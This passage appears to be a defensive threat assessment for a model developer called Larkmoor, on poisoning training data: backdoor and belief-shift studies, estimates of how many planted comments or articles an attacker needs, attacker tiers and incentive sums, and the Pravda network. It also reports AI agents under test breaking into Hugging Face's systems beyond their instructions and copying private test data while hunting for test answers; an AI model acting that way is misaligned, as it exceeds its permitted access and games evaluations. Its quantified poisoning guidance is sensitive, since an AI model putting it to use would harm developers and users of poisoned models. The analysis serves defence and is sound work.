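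The same researchers found that advertisements do not work for planting text. They saw no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots on Common Crawl pages, because the slots are mostly empty until a browser runs the page's code. When they revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs this code, most advertisements appeared, but inside frames that text extraction could not read, and none of the text outside the frames came from an advertiser. A company with a marketing budget could still get its text into a corpus through sponsored articles, which a publisher places on the page itself, but the researchers did not test these.

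Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much better than others. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages, the gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of them. In pages meant to teach a model to answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. Rewriting therefore protects against odd strings of characters but does little against propaganda in ordinary prose. Even the first protection is lost if the developer also trains on the original pages.

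### What later training removes

After learning from poisoned text, a model must still go through fine-tuning and preference tuning before anyone uses it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether poison from pretraining survives these stages. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and kept the later training data clean.

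Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. A second attack made the model repeat its confidential instructions. The third, belief manipulation, used poisoned text that favoured one side in comparisons such as the one between HP and Epson printers. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive in a usable form. The gibberish backdoor also survived when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million tokens.

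Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the training text. They argue that poisoning 0.1% of the text is realistic because an attacker could poison about 0.27% of their source corpus through Wikipedia alone. That figure relies on Carlini and colleagues' estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned, and an attacker would have to try to edit nearly every article to reach it.

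The most important gap in the study by Souly and colleagues is that they did not put their gibberish models through later training. They did so for models with a backdoor that switches to German, training them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for a model poisoned in pretraining, the rate fell almost to zero. This is encouraging for defenders, but the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer who has not discovered the backdoor usually would not know this.

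The evidence on beliefs is mixed. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company in each of three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a poison rate of 0.1%, poisoning raised this score by 19.0 points, but the increase fell to 2.6 points after fine-tuning. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

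With a hundredth as much poison, the largest model's increase was 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after. The test had only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, 60 in all, so two or three points correspond to one or two questions. When the planted text had no labels marking question and answer, as a real comment most likely wouldn't, the largest model scored 0.3 points below the clean one after tuning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the planted belief reaches users when the amount of poison is this small.

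Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted beliefs did last, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They appear to have planted all 100 comparisons in the same training run, so each would have made up only about 0.001% of the tokens. Repetition may explain the disagreement. Graf's team drew on 40 texts for each pair of companies, so at the lowest rate the largest model would have been trained on each text roughly 260 times. It may have memorised the wording without forming a preference that carries over into conversation. The two teams also used different data for tuning, and neither study shows which difference matters.

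The newest experiment suggests the opposite about model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

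When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, but on only 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters. Both rates were higher in larger models. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations, which a filter could also recognise more easily.

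In a single run with the weaker trigger, success fell to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens. Hu and colleagues did not test the more dangerous file-path trigger at such low rates, so nobody knows how few documents it needs.

Larkmoor can't draw a general rule from these studies about whether later training removes poison. Tuning on clean data nearly erased a preference between companies in one set of models but left a backdoor almost intact in another.

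### Larkmoor's estimates

To estimate how many comments an attacker would need, the team can start with the simplest calculation, dividing the number of documents that must reach the corpus by the inclusion probability. For the gibberish backdoor, this is 250 ÷ 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues make the same calculation and give a range of 100,000 to a million.

These are counts of pages sampled, not comments posted, because the inclusion probability also covers pages without a comment section. On a page that has one, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so the attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments.

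To estimate how much text would plant a belief, the team starts from 0.001% of tokens, the lowest rate that shifted the untuned models. That is 10 million tokens in Larkmoor's corpus. A planted comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 200,000 comments would have to reach the corpus, which implies about 150 million sampled pages.

That calculation assumes that an attack's success depends on the planted text's share of the corpus. If it depends on the number of planted comments instead, the team can take that number directly from the experiment. The model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens. Of these, 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or 10,400 comments, which implies about 8 million sampled pages. The results under the two assumptions differ by a factor of almost 20, and the gap would widen if Larkmoor's corpus grew.

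| Attack on Larkmoor | Comments that must reach the corpus | Pages sampled | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Belief shift, if count decides | 10,400 | 8 million | 260,000 |
| Belief shift, if share decides | 200,000 | 150 million | 5 million |

The first row combines two poorly matched studies. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them random, while the comments in the inclusion estimate were short, readable questions and answers. If the amount of poisoned text matters and not just the number of documents, an attacker would need 8,400 included comments of 50 tokens each to match the experiment's 420,000 tokens. To get that many included, the attacker would have to post about 210,000 comments instead of 6,300.

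The survival rate may not carry over either. A moderator is more likely to delete a comment full of random characters than a readable one, and such a comment may cause a filter to reject the whole page. If Larkmoor also rewrote its web text and discarded the originals, the 1.2% survival rate for gibberish would raise the number of sampled pages needed from 190,000 to over 15 million. That rate is only a rough guide because it comes from about three surviving pages out of 257.

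The two belief rows come from a single study and avoid this problem, but they describe the model before tuning. After tuning, no poison rate in that study had a clear effect on the largest model, so the table may understate the effort needed to influence users.

### Aims within reach of a small actor

One person, or a small group with ordinary skills and a few thousand dollars, could plausibly place a gibberish backdoor in a model's training data. Posting 6,300 comments by hand would take about 210 hours at two minutes each. Posting 210,000 would take 7,000 hours, so the group would need software and a way past spam controls. It is less certain that the backdoor would still work in the finished model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, such a backdoor survived later training, but it was planted with a million poisoned tokens, more than twice the amount in 250 of the longer documents. The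 group would also gain little, since the model would misbehave only when a prompt contained the trigger.

A backdoor in an agent would do far more harm. The 2,500 documents in the smallest test came to about 500,000 tokens, which a small group could easily write and publish. An attacker who wants to break into any one of many computers needs only a few successes, so a success rate of 1.4% could be enough. The team should treat this attack as possible for a small actor, with low confidence, until someone tests the stronger trigger with a few thousand documents.

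Planting web text seems unlikely to work for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Only one of these experiments tried this from pretraining, and clean safety training removed the backdoor. Poisoning fine-tuning data looks more effective, and the experiments that did so needed about 50 to 1,000 poisoned examples. A contractor who writes 20 sample answers a day could produce 1,000 in 50 working days, although the supplier's reviewers might notice. One insider at an annotation supplier may therefore be a greater threat than an outsider who posts thousands of comments.

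A small actor who relies on comments could not shift a belief about a well-covered subject. If the effect depends on the planted text's share of the training data, the actor would need 5 million comments, and posting them by hand at the same pace would take one person over 80 years of full-time work. Publishing whole articles is more efficient, because the attacker controls the entire page and a lapsed domain costs little. Ten million tokens is about 10,000 articles of average length. If filters passed such articles at the 5.5% rate measured for pages with comments, the attacker would have to publish about 180,000. A language model could write them cheaply, but the attacker would still have to get them crawled and past the filters that remove near-duplicates, and tuning might then erase most of the effect.

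False beliefs about obscure subjects could be much easier to plant, but neither belief experiment varied how much honest text the corpus contained about the subject. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at different rates in their own training runs and check which ones last. Larkmoor could test the effect of obscurity the same way, using invented facts about famous places and about places that hardly anyone has written about.

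## What professional hackers and state services can do that others cannot

Larkmoor's estimates so far assume an attacker who does not break into other people's systems and uses comments, new web pages and lapsed domains. Someone who can break into a publisher or place a worker at an annotation supplier needs much less text. The team estimates that an attacker would have to publish about 180,000 articles on the open web to get 10,000 past the filters, which is enough to shift a belief. An intruder who could alter the files that publishers prepare for delivery would have to replace only 10,000 of Larkmoor's 9 million licensed articles, or about 0.1%, provided that Larkmoor does not filter licensed text.

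The security team rates actors by their money, staff and patience, their access to a source or the people who run it, and any legal power they have over those people.

### Five tiers drawn up for theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, sorts thieves who want to copy a model's weights into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the resources a single operation can draw on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The figures are rough upper limits, and each tier includes the abilities of the tiers below it.

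| Tier | Staff | Time | Budget | Other advantages | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
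| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Legal cover, interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

RAND left out training-data poisoning because it is unlikely to be part of a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply RAND's tiers to the theft of design secrets and include poisoning only as a way to make a model leak those secrets. Neither report estimates what it takes to corrupt a dataset.

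This matters most for the least capable attackers. A thief has to get into the developer's systems and carry something out, whereas a poisoner can wait for the developer to collect the text, so a company that can keep amateurs away from its model may still train on what they write. OC1's $1,000 budget would have covered the lapsed domains in the COYO-700M example. Posting 6,300 comments by hand would take a little over five weeks of full-time work, which is within an OC2 attacker's means.

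OC3 covers both criminal groups and insiders, because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. Larkmoor's team rates the two separately because they pose different problems for a corpus. A contractor with no money can alter the sample answers they write, while ten experienced hackers with $1 million must first break into the supplier.

RAND asked experts how feasible 38 methods of attack were for each tier. They judged eight likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. By that estimate, a criminal group could attempt at most 30 of the 38. A state has a few more methods available and can use the others more often and for longer.

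The experts agreed less about the upper tiers than about the lower ones, and the public record is a poor guide to who is right. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, known cases understate what states can do, but outsiders cannot check the claim. In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea interview with a researcher on military cyber forces, the host says that many past operations look messier and less successful on close inspection than press coverage suggested. States may well fail more often than the public assumes, even if many of their attacks stay secret.

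Budgets give a rough idea of how many operations a state could fund. RAND cites at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations at the US Department of Defense in 2020, and an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. Even the lower North Korean figure would cover 40 operations at $10 million each, the ceiling for OC4. The number could be higher, because a service that already owns its tools and infrastructure pays only the extra cost of reusing them.

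### Eight kinds of actor

Hershkovitz's primer sorts attackers by who they are, listing nation-states, state-aligned proxies, insiders, corporate competitors, cybercriminal organisations, supply-chain actors, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) and low-resource actors such as hobbyists. Planners can use this list to consider motives and RAND's tiers to judge how strong a defence each actor calls for. One class can span several tiers. For example, a competitor with no hackers on its staff can do no more than a hobbyist until it hires some.

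Supply-chain actors fit awkwardly in the list because the name describes a position in the supply chain, not a kind of attacker. The class includes both someone who uploads a poisoned model and a host that unknowingly passes it on. It is more useful for Larkmoor to ask which of the other seven classes could take over a supplier.

The list is also a weak record of events. Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to state-aligned contractors, but his references for this are academic papers, including a 2017 laboratory study. He also says that criminal groups now sell "data poisoning-as-a-service", and his sources for that include company blogs and general websites. The classes are plausible, but operations with aims other than data poisoning give better evidence of what each class can do.

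### Breaking into a dataset host

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a major host of public datasets and models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed this a few days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

Larkmoor's main concern is whether the agents altered any training data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and no evidence of tampering with public ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private test data into a public dataset on the site. That addition was unauthorised, but OpenAI attributes the breach to a search for test answers, and the published accounts otherwise describe agents reading or copying data.

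Hugging Face later reported no database writes from the machines it had examined, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach warns that a lack of unauthorised releases does not prove the agents were unable to make one. OpenAI's timeline lists 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access, so the agents could presumably have changed files belonging to those users. The outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July and concentrated on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it does not settle the matter either.

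*It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) describes an earlier intrusion at Hugging Face, involving unauthorised access to authentication secrets on Spaces, the part of the site where members share AI applications. Such a secret works like a password, and a thief could use one with the right permissions to change the owner's datasets. The company did not report any altered data in its warning.

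RAND cites a similar case from 2010, in which intruders at Google could alter its source code. In all three cases, people know more about what the intruders could reach than about what they changed. Copying a file may leave signs of a large transfer, but editing a few hundred lines moves hardly any data, so a host that looks only for data theft might miss an alteration.

The hub dataset is a small part of Larkmoor's training text but an attractive target. The team uses it for fine-tuning, so an intruder with the uploader's password could release a single new version with enough poisoned examples to affect the model.

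### Getting someone inside

Hershkovitz distinguishes malicious insiders, who act out of grievance and tend to do conspicuous damage, from co-opted insiders, who work for a state service, a competitor or a criminal group seeking a subtle, lasting change. Larkmoor should worry more about co-opted insiders, because a reviewer can easily catch a resentful contractor who fills sample answers with nonsense.

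RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked methods like these, which work through people, as their highest concern, ahead of purely technical attacks. That ranking is only partly relevant to poisoning, because some of the concern is that employees will give away secrets in conversation, which cannot alter a dataset. Bribery and job placement are still a poisoning risk because either can give an attacker control of someone who writes training data.

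North Korea has placed workers in foreign companies on a large scale. *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, an account by the British broadcaster LBC of a report from the security company TrendAI, describes North Korean operatives who change their appearance on camera and use chatbots to answer technical questions during job interviews. The US Department of Justice disclosed a scheme in which North Korean IT workers used false identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. In at least one case, they gained access to sensitive technical information at a defence contractor. TrendAI's researchers say such applicants increasingly target AI companies.

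The workers earn money for the regime and get access to confidential material. LBC does not mention any tampering with training text, so the case shows only that a state can get people hired under false names, including at the kind of company that trains models.

A state or a well-organised group can also place several contractors at once. One contractor would need 50 working days to write 1,000 poisoned sample answers, but five could do it in ten, writing only 200 each. If each also wrote honest answers, a reviewer who judged one person's work at a time would have less reason to be suspicious.

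### Power over networks, companies and time

OC4 is the lowest tier in which RAND includes interception of communications, which would let an attacker replace a file on its way to Larkmoor. In 2015, a Chinese system nicknamed the Great Cannon intercepted web traffic bound for the search company Baidu's servers and returned malicious code to some visitors. The code made their browsers overload other websites, and the attack did not involve training data. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so an attacker would also need a stolen key or a forged certificate to replace Larkmoor's downloads.

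A government also has legal power over companies in its own country. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign attacker, but RAND warns that companies have a much harder time protecting themselves from intelligence services that use state power at home. In 2013 an American court ordered Lavabit, a small email provider, to hand over its encryption keys so that the authorities could read messages, and barred its owner from talking about the order. There seems to be no public case of a government ordering a supplier to alter training text, though such an order could well be secret. Because a government can compel a publisher in a way no criminal group can, Larkmoor should record the country in which each supplier operates.

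Buying a supplier takes only money and can be lawful. The new owner of a news archive or an annotation company controls everything it delivers and takes over its existing contracts. The best-known case of a state doing this in secret is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines that the American and West German intelligence services bought in 1970. For decades it sold weakened machines to foreign governments. The services wanted to read those governments' messages, but the case also shows that an intelligence service can own a trusted supplier for a long time without the customers finding out.

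A cheaper method is to pay for space in a publication. LBC describes a group linked to China that used AI to turn Chinese-language material into Spanish articles attacking the United States. Some appeared, partly through paid placements, in mainstream Latin American news outlets, which are the kind of source that Larkmoor licenses. The articles seem to have been meant for human readers, but a developer who licensed the outlets' archives would still receive them.

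Patience helps where attackers need time to earn trust. In the XZ Utils case, someone contributed to a compression tool for more than two years before hiding a backdoor in it. A service could build up a respected encyclopaedia account or a credible news site in the same way. A well-funded service could also train its own models to see which texts work before planting them, whereas an ordinary attacker doesn't know whether a text will pass the filters or survive later training. The experiment that established the figure of 250 documents involved training 72 models, which is beyond a hobbyist but would take only a small part of an OC4 budget.

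### Hired hackers and state contractors

An actor without skilled staff can hire some. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) describes a "grand cyber arms bazaar" in which advanced tools are available from companies, criminals and open-source projects. It divides actors into established, emerging and opportunistic groups, and places both nation-states and criminal organisations in the emerging group. The Atlantic Council's *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (2021) breaks the trade into five parts: finding vulnerabilities, writing malicious software, running the systems that control it, managing operations, and training. A customer that already has most of these can buy the missing part.

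The option of hiring hackers raises the rating of anyone with money, such as a competitor or a wealthy political group. It does not make them equal to a state, because a hired hacker cannot give a customer legal cover or control of a national network. The customer also needs someone who understands training. Some sets of poisoned examples work far better than others, so an intruder who gets into the right system but inserts badly chosen text may achieve little. A rival AI developer already has that knowledge, but a political group usually does not.

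A state contractor is in a stronger position because the state may protect the contractor from prosecution and share its own access. Hershkovitz includes in this group "patriotic hackers", private companies aligned with a government, and firms that sell AI services. The firms deserve particular attention from Larkmoor because a company that really sells labelled data could have honest customers and good references, and still alter one delivery at a government's request.

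Criminal and state work also overlap. Google's *Cybercrime multifaceted national security threat* describes collaboration between criminals and states, and notes that North Korea steals cryptocurrency from exchanges and individuals, which is ordinary crime on behalf of a government. It also says that when police break up one criminal group, others offering the same service soon replace it. A state that loses a contractor can therefore find another.

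Hershkovitz gives two examples of such mixed operations, but neither fully supports the point. He attributes NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, partly to "semi-criminal affiliates" of Russian military intelligence. However, the Justice Department notice he cites is about charges against six officers of that service, which suggests that the state's own staff did the work. He also connects a network of Wikipedia editors to the United Front Work Department, a Chinese Communist Party body, and to paid freelancers. He cites a 2021 BBC report headlined "Wikipedia blames pro-China infiltration for bans". The headline supports the claim of infiltration but doesn't mention the department or the payments. Only the Wikipedia case involved a source that developers use for training.

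Larkmoor's team asks what a criminal group could do alone and what a government could add. It does not try to decide in advance whether the group has a sponsor, because criminal and state-sponsored groups are so hard to tell apart.

### How AI changes the tiers

In its tiers, RAND treats a larger staff as a sign of a stronger actor. That made sense in 2024, when every hour of skilled work required a skilled person. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, partly because enough experts are hard to assemble.

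AI agents, which can carry out a long series of steps on a computer, have begun to remove that limit. In an earlier RAND study, people who attempted hacking tasks with AI assistance generally struggled and almost never solved the harder ones, and the benefit of the assistance was not statistically significant. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with humans and concluded that the AI that existed by April 2026 makes hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise, a change that took about a year.

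The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can also succeed against a real company. They spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend, and its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. RAND's OC3, by comparison, describes ten professionals working for several months. But this comparison overstates what an ordinary attacker could do, because OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards and the main one was an internal research model that the public could not use. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so Larkmoor should treat the advantage of professional hackers and state services as temporary.

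Some professional attackers already use AI to help their malware avoid detection. According to LBC, TrendAI's report describes a Russian-linked spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, which the AI company Anthropic first reported. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. People still directed the operation, and TrendAI found no evidence of Russian campaigns running entirely without supervision.

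Cutting off an attacker's AI service may not help for long. In another of TrendAI's cases, a hacker was using an American service to steal passwords and switched to a Chinese one when the American one stopped working reliably. TrendAI sells security products and has an interest in describing a growing threat, but the two incidents are specific, and the company whose model the attackers used reported the first.

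AI lowers some barriers to poisoning much more than others. It can write thousands of varied articles, help an applicant through an interview and carry out part of an intrusion, but it cannot give anyone legal power over a publisher or control of a national network. A new account also gains little from better writing if a project's maintainers trust only people they have worked with for years. The team therefore rates small actors about one tier higher for intrusion and does not change its assessment of states' advantages.

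### Ratings for Larkmoor

Every class of attacker can use the public routes, so the team rates what each could do to Larkmoor's closed sources: the licensed archives, someone else's dataset on a hub, and the sample answers. "High" means the class could probably place enough text to affect the model. "Medium" means it would need hired help, luck or someone's mistake, and "low" means it would probably be limited to the public routes. The ratings are judgements of ability, not of whether anyone would want to attack.

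| Class | Nearest RAND tier | What it adds to the public routes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | OC4 to OC5 | Interception, legal orders, several insiders at once, years of preparation | High |
| State-aligned proxies | OC3 to OC4 | A real business as cover, plus whatever the sponsor lends | High |
| Insiders | OC3 | Permission to write or edit one supplier's data | High at their own workplace, low elsewhere |
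| Cybercriminal organisations | OC3 | Intrusion into hubs and suppliers | Medium |
| Corporate competitors | OC2 to OC3, with hired help | Knowledge of training, money to buy a supplier | Medium |
| Supply-chain actors | None | Control of the data they deliver | High for their own data |
| Hacktivists | OC1 to OC2 | Volunteers who can post and edit in large numbers | Low |
| Low-resource actors | OC1, or OC2 with AI agents | Little, apart from intrusion with the help of AI | Low, but rising |

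The rating for criminal groups is the most debatable. The intrusion at Mercor shows that an outsider can get into an annotation supplier, which would justify "high" if access were all that mattered. The team chose "medium" because a criminal group would also have to know which examples to change and how to change them without a reviewer noticing. A group that hired someone with experience training models would get a higher rating.

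The "High" rating for nation-states applies to some states more than others. Only a government with authority over a supplier can compel it, and only one that controls part of the network can intercept a download. If all of Larkmoor's publishers operate in one country, another country's service would have to bribe, buy or break its way in, much as a criminal group would, though with more people and time.

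The RAND and Hershkovitz schemes both assume that a person or an organisation decides to attack, so neither covers what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents broke in without a human directing them to. The team adds a ninth entry for AI agents that go beyond their instructions and rates it "medium", with low confidence. Such an agent could poison a model without intending to. If it gained write access to a dataset while looking for something else, it could alter the data by accident, or leave notes for other agents in files that a developer later uses for training.

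## Who gains from poisoning, and who has been seen trying

Larkmoor's ratings cover what each class of attacker could do, but most people who could poison a corpus will never try. To estimate *p*, the yearly probability of an attack, the team also has to work out what an attacker would gain. It then compares the answer with the few cases in which somebody seems to have tried.

### The incentive sum

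An attacker who treated poisoning as an investment would calculate the expected gain, *G*:

*G* = *i* × *s* × *r* × *V* − *C* − *x* × *F*

Here *i* is the chance that enough planted text gets into the corpus, *s* is the chance that the resulting behaviour survives later training, and *r* is the chance that the finished model reaches the people or systems the attacker is targeting. *V* is what success would be worth, and *C* is the cost of the operation. The last term is the chance of exposure, *x*, times the resulting penalty, *F*, which could be a prison sentence, a lawsuit or a lost reputation.

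The first three terms multiply, so an attacker with a 50% chance at each step succeeds only one time in eight but pays the cost of every attempt.

Larkmoor's team works out the sum for five attackers. All the inputs are guesses, and the dollar values are the least reliable, but the results show which term matters most for each attacker.

| Attacker and aim | *i* | *s* | *r* | *V* | *C* | *x* × *F* | *G* |
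|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State seeking influence: shift a belief about a disputed territory | 50% | 20% | 90% | $20 million | $1 million | 50% × $200,000 | +$700,000 |
| State preparing sabotage: plant a backdoor in an AI agent | 50% | 30% | 5% | $200 million | $5 million | 20% × $20 million | −$7.5 million |
| Criminal: plant a backdoor that steals passwords | 50% | 10% | 20% | $2 million | $50,000 | 20% × $1 million | −$230,000 |
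| Commercial rival: make models disparage a competitor's product | 50% | 10% | 90% | $5 million | $200,000 | 10% × $50 million | −$5 million |
| Activist: make models write worse code | 30% | 10% | 100% | $100,000 | $2,000 | None | +$1,000 |

The state seeking influence benefits most on balance, mainly because exposure does it so little harm. A government whose propaganda sites are already notorious loses almost nothing when another agency names them. It can also reach its target easily, because the target is anyone who asks about the territory.

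Sabotage loses money because *r* is low. The target has to use this developer's model, in the right version, and feed it the trigger. With the other inputs unchanged, success would have to be worth more than $1.2 billion for the attack to be profitable. A service preparing for war might value it that highly. It could also choose a trigger that the target's own systems produce, such as the file path containing a company's name in Hu and colleagues' experiment. If that raised *r* to 50%, the loss of $7.5 million would become a gain of $6 million.

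Criminals have better options than poisoning training text. The group that compromised LiteLLM was collecting passwords within hours, while a poisoned model might not appear for a year. Hershkovitz suggests that criminals would rather poison fraud-detection models to make them miss illegal payments. The motive makes sense, but banks train such models largely on their own transaction records, so this threatens banks more than Larkmoor.

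For the rival, the penalty outweighs everything else, because a company has assets to lose and employees who may talk, and a court could award damages far larger than the extra sales. The activist has few assets and may not want to hide. An activist who announces the attack gets publicity even if no model learns anything from the poisoned text, and the sum leaves out that benefit unless *V* includes it.

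### A faster route through search

Someone who wants to change a chatbot's answers can plant pages for its search to retrieve instead of poisoning its training data. They can then check the answers and adjust the text, whereas a poisoner has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release to learn whether the attack worked.

Retrieved text can change a model's answers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about territorial disputes along with articles from a country's state media. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners.

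Waiting also makes success worth less. If an attacker discounts future gains at a yearly rate *d* and has to wait *t* years, the value falls to

*V* / (1 + *d*)^*t*

A payoff that takes two years to arrive is worth about 9% less to a government that discounts at 5% a year, and 75% less to a criminal who wants money now and discounts at 100% a year.

States can be patient, as the XZ Utils and Crypto AG cases show, but patience only helps with claims that will still matter when the model is released. In two years, people will probably still be asking who owns Crimea. They are less likely to ask whether President Zelensky banned Donald Trump's social network in Ukraine, which is one of the false stories the Pravda network has spread.

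The objection fails for influence because a state does not have to choose. Training crawlers can also read the pages it publishes for search engines, so poisoning adds almost nothing to the cost of ordinary propaganda. In the table, cutting *C* to zero raises the state's gain from $700,000 to $1.7 million.

The argument that attackers have little reason to poison training data is much stronger for sabotage than for propaganda. Text that installs a backdoor has no use as propaganda, so the attacker has to produce it separately. A hidden instruction on a web page can misdirect an agent the same day, while poisoned text has no effect until a model is trained on it.

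### Who runs the Pravda network, and why

The Pravda network is the example writers cite most often as proof that a state is poisoning training data. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. VIGINUM identified the network's administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). TigerWeb's owner used to work for a company that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government. This is good evidence of a Russian operator, but it does not establish which state body, if any, funds or directs the network.

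American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) gives the best-known figure for the network's size. The project, an American non-profit, found 97 sites across 182 domains and subdomains. Its researchers picked ten sites at random and found that they published an average of 213.4 articles each in 48 hours. From this they estimated that the whole network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year.

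The multiplication is slightly off, since 97 times 213.4 is about 20,700. The small sample is a bigger problem. The Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles, and without it the estimate would fall to about 2 million a year. But the sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The network probably does publish millions of articles a year, but the estimate's second digit is unreliable.

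The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web to influence language models, and considered it the network's most likely purpose because the sites serve people so badly. The sites have no search function, their pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

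They also offered two other explanations, which could both be true. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that other outlets and encyclopaedias pick up their stories, or they may want people to see the same claim in several places and come to believe it. The evidence would also make sense if somebody simply pays the operators by volume. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a contractor who has to report large numbers can do so even if nobody reads the stories.

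The project dates the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and treats the timing as evidence of intent. NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and the project itself gives early 2022 in a footnote to its report. The 2022 and 2023 dates may refer to different parts of a larger group of sites, but the argument works only for the 2023 date.

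The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. At a round table there in January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard treats this as a preview of what the Pravda network does, but Dougan belongs to a different operation, CopyCop. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, attributes part of CopyCop's activity to him and cites findings by the US Treasury and the *Washington Post* that link him to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. His words are good evidence that somebody close to a Russian state service wants to influence models, but weaker evidence of what TigerWeb wants.

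### What the chatbot audits measured

For its March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts about each claim: one neutral, one worded as if the claim were true, and one meant to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it also advised caution.

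The headline rate of 33% thus combines answers given to a curious user with answers given to somebody trying to make the chatbot fail. It is also little evidence about the Pravda network in particular. The rate works out to 151 answers that repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda story, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 false answers therefore did not link to the network, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. NewsGuard had found almost the same rate in 2024, when it tested claims from Dougan's sites. For that test, the breakdown in Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* gives 181 false answers out of 570, or 31.75%, of which 29 carried a disclaimer.

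Several of NewsGuard's examples can only have come from a web search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published its findings two weeks later, and no developer trains and releases a model that quickly.

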